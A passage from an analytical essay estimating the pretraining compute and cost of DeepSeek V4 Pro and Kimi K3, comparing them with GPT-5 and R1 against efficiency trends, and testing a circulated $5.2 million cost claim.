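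To judge the newcomer's skill, we should ask what its methods would have cost without the teacher, which is $20 million. If other improvements cut costs fivefold a year, the expected cost without distillation is also $20 million, so the newcomer is on trend. Comparing its actual cost of $5 million with that $20 million would credit the newcomer with a fourfold saving that came from the teacher. The $5 million can be compared with a trend only if the annual reduction factor, g, includes distillation, as a catch-up rate normally does. Here that g is 20, which also puts the newcomer on trend.

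Adding a share of the teacher's $100 million wouldn't help answer either question. The full amount matters for a third question, what it costs to create a capability that no existing model has. A teacher's cost also belongs in a company's R&D budget when the company trained the teacher itself, as DeepSeek did with the R1-series model it used for V3. If leading developers stop selling access to their best models, as Epoch AI thinks they might, newcomers will lose the $5 million option. The cost without a teacher would then better indicate how quickly a capability can spread.

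## The method applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Estimating a model's pretraining compute requires its active parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek published both for V4 Pro, but Moonshot published only the active parameter count for K3.

### V4 Pro's training compute

According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining therefore took

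6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about three times V3's total. DeepSeek describes the pretraining run in detail, down to the learning rate, but the training sections of its report give no GPU-hours or cost. At V3's average speed per chip, this much compute would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Both estimates are probably somewhat low. The rule of thumb leaves out part of the computation in attention, which added about an eighth for V3. V4 Pro's pretraining also ran less smoothly than V3's, which never went back to an earlier checkpoint. When the error jumped suddenly during V4's training, DeepSeek went back a short way and continued in a safer mode that ran about 20% slower. DeepSeek says the overall delay was negligible.

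Post-training is a bigger omission. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one model. For R1, all the training after the base model added only about 5% to the cost, but training ten specialists could add far more. DeepSeek made the specialists for V4, so their compute belongs in the total. It is unknown whether DeepSeek also distilled from other companies' models. The Decoder noted that the technical report does not confirm the frequent suspicion that DeepSeek distills directly from GPT or Claude.

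These figures apply only to the April version. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek replaced it on August 13 with a version that was much better at agentic tasks. Using the August version's scores with the April version's compute would make V4 Pro look more efficient than it is.

### The $5.2 million figure

An unsourced training cost of $5.2 million circulated after V4's release. Foxxe Labs' *DeepSeek V4's $5.2M Training Cost Disrupts US AI Dominance* called it an estimate and put it at 1–2% of the "$100+ million" budgets usual for such models. But $5.2 million is 5.2% of $100 million, and a 1–2% share would imply a budget of $260 million to $520 million.

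At $2 an hour, $5.2 million pays for 2.6 million GPU-hours. Finishing V4 Pro's pretraining in that time would have required each chip to average about 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP per second. The H800's 16-bit peak is slightly lower, at 9.9 × 10^14, so 16-bit training on that chip could not have fit within this budget.

8-bit arithmetic doubles the chip's peak speed, so the required speed is 52% of the peak. That is physically possible but very unlikely. V3 also did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit format, and its chips averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 17% of the 8-bit peak. V4 Pro's training would have had to run three times as fast as V3's on the same kind of chip. DeepSeek used a 4-bit format in post-training, but the training computations still ran in 8-bit.

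A lower hourly price could also explain the figure. At V3's speed, $5.2 million would mean $0.66 per GPU-hour, about 40% of the $1.67 estimated earlier as the full cost of owning a chip. DeepSeek might get near $0.66 by counting only electricity and the remaining depreciation on old chips, but the result would not be comparable to a rental cost.

The $5.2 million figure may have come from V3. It is close to the $5.3 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's pretraining. AI Newspaper Today's *DeepSeek V4*, which repeated the figure, also gave V4 about 37 billion active parameters, the same as V3. Foxxe Labs described V4 as a one-trillion-parameter model, which is wrong for both versions. The $5.2 million would be believable for V4 Flash, the smaller version, which uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. That training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost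 about $4 million at V3's speed and price.

If the trend calculation used $5.2 million for V4 Pro instead of the $16 million estimate, the model would look about three times as efficient.

### How much compute GPT-5 used

CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. With GPT-5 as the reference model, s is 1. The expected ratio is then 2.5 for g = 4, 4.6 for g = 10, 7.4 for g = 20 and 15 for g = 60. Both totals are in FLOP, so chip prices don't affect the comparison.

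The actual ratio is much harder to get because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI says the final run very likely used less than GPT-4.5's. It explains that reinforcement learning had become a much better use of extra compute than pretraining, but OpenAI lacked the time and data to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one.

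That gives a rough ceiling of about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size and training time and assuming 35% utilization. Using the low ends of both ranges would halve the estimate, and using the high ends would double it.

Other evidence suggests a lower figure. Epoch AI has elsewhere put GPT-5 at about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be 10^26 FLOP. It also notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If that is true of GPT-5, it used less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If reasoning methods cut the compute needed tenfold, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4.5 with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a low but possible figure for GPT-5.

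We can be fairly confident that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but how much it used is uncertain by about a factor of ten. I would start with 10^26 because it comes from a direct comparison with Grok 4, though Grok 4's total is itself an outside estimate.

Estimating GPT-5's compute by extending the old GPT trend would be a bad mistake. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the one before, which would have put GPT-5's pretraining at 10^27 FLOP. V4 Pro would then seem to have used a hundredth of GPT-5's compute, and to have beaten even a tenfold yearly fall by a factor of 22.

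### V4 Pro against GPT-5

The table shows the actual ratio divided by the expected one. A result of 2 means V4 Pro used half the compute the trend predicts, and a result of 0.5 means it used twice as much.

| GPT-5's compute (FLOP) | Actual ratio | g = 4 | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
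| 10^26 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 × 10^26 | 24 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

If GPT-5 used 10^26 FLOP and g is 10, V4 Pro used a little less than half the expected compute. This is good but not extraordinary, because individual models often differ from the trend by a factor of two or three.

Two corrections could remove the lead. First, the estimates for GPT-5 are meant to cover its whole final run, including substantial reinforcement learning, while V4 Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 covers only pretraining. If DeepSeek's post-training took as much compute as its pretraining, the actual ratio drops from 10 to 5, which is almost exactly on trend. DeepSeek's statements about the specialists don't rule this out.

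The other correction is to the time between the training runs. The two releases were eight months apart, but OpenAI may have pretrained GPT-5's base model well before August 2025. If the training runs were a year apart, the expected ratio at g = 10 would be 10, and V4 Pro would be on trend even without counting its post-training.

### Why a shorter lag makes V4 Pro look cheaper

If we accept the two-month lag implied by the tests DeepSeek chose, the reference model is Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and s is again 1. But methods improve much less in two months than in eight, so the expected ratio is only 1.3 at g = 4, 1.5 at g = 10, 1.6 at g = 20 and 2.0 at g = 60. To be on trend, V4 Pro would have had to use between about half and three-quarters as much compute as the reference model.

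We have no good compute estimate for either reference model, but we can make the same comparison through GPT-5. If V4 Pro trails the frontier by two months instead of eight, it is six months of frontier progress ahead of GPT-5. Effective compute at the frontier grows about 26-fold a year, so six months is a factor of 5.1 and s is 0.2. At g = 10, the expected ratio drops from 4.6 to 0.9. V4 Pro should then have needed slightly more compute than GPT-5, yet on the 10^26 estimate it used about a tenth. Its lead over the trend grows from a factor of 2.2 to 11 because the same compute would have produced a much better model.

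In its technical report, DeepSeek states a lag of three to six months, which gives a lead of 3.8 to 8.6 over the trend. But that lag is for reasoning, and in DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks with software tools, V4 Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5.

The eight-month lag has better support because two separate evaluations gave the same result. Anyone who claims a large breakthrough for V4 Pro is therefore relying on DeepSeek's choice of tests and a guess about OpenAI's compute.

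### DeepSeek's R1 as the reference

DeepSeek's R1 is a useful second reference because we know its compute much better than GPT-5's. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so V4 Pro used 2.4 times as much, and the actual ratio is 0.41. Both models reason before they answer, so the one-time gain from reasoning doesn't distort the result.

V4 Pro scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 10 points above R1's 139.7. Gaining those 10 points on R1's scaling curve would have taken about 12 times R1's compute, so s is 0.08. DeepSeek released the models 15 months apart. At g = 10, the methods should have become 18 times as efficient in that time, which gives an expected ratio of 1.5. V4 Pro used about three and a half times the compute the trend predicts.

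V4 Pro would be on trend if g were 3.6. If k, the assumed gain from extra compute, varies across the values from the Llama families, this figure ranges from 2.6 to 8. If k stays at its usual value and V4 Pro's index score varies across its full range, the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 15. Even 15 is well below 33, the g at which V4 Pro would be on trend against GPT-5 if GPT-5's training took 10^26 FLOP.

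Part of the disagreement comes from using R1 as the reference. DeepSeek was already using compute unusually well in early 2025, so its next large improvement was harder to find. Comparing a model with a wastefully trained one makes its improvement look larger, as happened when V3 was compared with Llama 3.1 405B.

GPT-5's compute may also be lower than 10^26. GPT-5 scores 150.0, and reaching that score with R1's methods from January 2025 would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months later and had probably improved on those methods by then. At 5 × 10^25, the actual ratio for V4 Pro is about 5, close to what the trend predicts at g = 10. The same uncertainty about k allows any figure from 3.5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so this estimate is not decisive. Still, I think "roughly on trend" fits V4 Pro better than "breakthrough".

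### Kimi K3 and the market

Investors reacted to K3 before anyone outside Moonshot could have estimated its training cost. 钛媒体's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, a Chinese commentary published four days after the release, reported that on the release day, July 17, shares in Z.ai fell 28.49% and shares in MiniMax fell 15.62%. Z.ai's shares fell another 19.56% on July 20, for a two-day loss of about 42%.

In January 2025, the heaviest losses had been among companies that sell chips and power. This time, shares in K3's direct competitors fell sharply. According to the commentary, investors saw how quickly a model company could lose its lead. They were reacting to K3's quality, so the fall is weak evidence about training costs. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3 had also revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts expected demand for compute to keep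 rising.

### The claim that Chinese models cost a tenth as much

The closest support for a one-to-ten ratio is Epoch AI's essay comparing developers with much and little compute. Its main evidence is that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. These are company budgets, which include experiments, and they don't cover Moonshot. The essay's other tenfold gap, between R1 and o1, depends on the speculative figure for o1. The essay was published in April, three months before K3, so it can't be evidence about K3's cost.

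The price ratio is similar. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek would charge $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic. V4 Pro's output is therefore seven to nine times cheaper, but we can't infer its training cost from that.

Even if a Chinese model did cost a tenth as much to train as the best American model of the same month, that might be on trend. A model eight months behind the frontier needs about a ninth of the frontier model's compute, because s is about 9 and there is no age gap to add. A tenth of the cost would be impressive only if the model had nearly caught up with the frontier.

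### What can be estimated for K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, more than twice as many as V4 Pro uses. But 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to K3's pretraining, says that Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours, or the number and type of chips.

Without K3's token count, we can only work out what different counts would imply. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for K3's predecessor, which is a reasonable lower figure. V4 Pro's 33 trillion is another possibility. Applying the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter to all of K3's parameters gives a higher figure of 56 trillion. That version of the rule came close for V3 and V4 Pro, but V4 Flash trained on more than five times as many tokens as the rule predicts.

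The table assumes V3's speed per chip and a price of $2 an hour. The last column shows the score K3 would need on the Epoch Capabilities Index to be on trend, with V4 Pro as the reference model and g at 10. A higher score would mean that K3 did better than the trend.

| Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Cost | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million | $16 million | 152 |
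| 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17 million | $33 million | 155 |
| 56 trillion | 3.5 × 10^25 | 28 million | $56 million | 157 |

If K3 trained on as much text as K2, it used almost the same amount of compute as V4 Pro. K3 came out less than three months after V4 Pro, and in that time the trend would have lowered costs by a factor of only 1.7. K3 would therefore need to be about two points better than V4 Pro to be on trend.

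Hardware doesn't narrow the range much. The Chinese guide guesses that Moonshot had resources similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of H100-generation chips but no large systems of the newest kind. On 5,000 such chips, pretraining would take 65 days for the smallest amount of text, 139 days for the middle amount and 235 days for the largest. Taking 235 days is rather long for a company that had released K2 only a year earlier, but Moonshot could have used more chips.

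These costs also leave out post-training, which was evidently large. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models and distilled them into K3. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers where a model can practice tasks) across training and evaluation.

We also lack a reliable overall score for K3. It topped a public ranking for web programming within hours of its release and came within four points of Claude Fable 5 on Moonshot's own programming benchmark. But it was far behind the best American models at hacking in the tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The programming results alone could put K3 near the frontier, while the hacking results suggest a longer lag, and neither set of results measures general capability.

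Moonshot says K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, a figure we can compare with the trend without knowing K3's token count. K2 came out a year earlier, so this is a yearly rate, and it is close to the 2.8-fold yearly fall that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in the pretraining compute needed for a given performance. Moonshot's figure is self-reported and covers only its own pretraining, but it is consistent with ordinary progress. It also suggests that K3 trained on more text than K2. With K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, K3 would have had only about 8 times K2's effective compute, in a year when the frontier's probably grew 15- to 26-fold. With 33 trillion tokens, it would have had 17 times as much as K2.

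### Which inputs decide the verdicts

The next table changes one input at a time. The starting point for V4 Pro assumes 10^26 FLOP for GPT-5, an eight-month age gap, equal capability, a g of 10 and no allowance for post-training. Under these assumptions, V4 Pro used 2.2 times less compute than the trend predicts. There is no verdict for K3, so the table shows how each change affects the score K3 would need to be on trend. That score starts at 155, assuming 33 trillion tokens.

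| Model | Input | Range | Result across the range | Where the evidence disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | GPT-5's compute | 2.3 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 times dearer to 5 times cheaper | The comparison with Grok 4 gives 10^26, and R1's efficiency suggests about half that |
| V4 Pro | Lag behind the frontier | 8 to 2 months | 2.2 to 11 times cheaper | CAISI and Epoch AI's index find 8 months, and DeepSeek's chosen tests imply 2 |
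| V4 Pro | g | 3 to 20 | 5 to 1.4 times cheaper | Formulas fitted to many models mostly give lower rates than the least compute used at each score |
| V4 Pro | Age gap | 8 to 12 months | 2.2 times cheaper to on trend | Release dates are known, but GPT-5's training dates are not |
| V4 Pro | Post-training compute | None to as much as pretraining | 2.2 to 1.1 times cheaper | DeepSeek describes the stages but not their compute |
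| K3 | Training tokens | 15.5 to 56 trillion | Score of 152 to 157 | K2's text and the Chinchilla rule point to very different amounts |
| K3 | g | 3 to 20 | Score of 154 to 155 | The same dispute matters little over three months |
| K3 | Capability | No reliable overall score | No verdict | Programming tests put K3 much closer to the frontier than hacking tests do |
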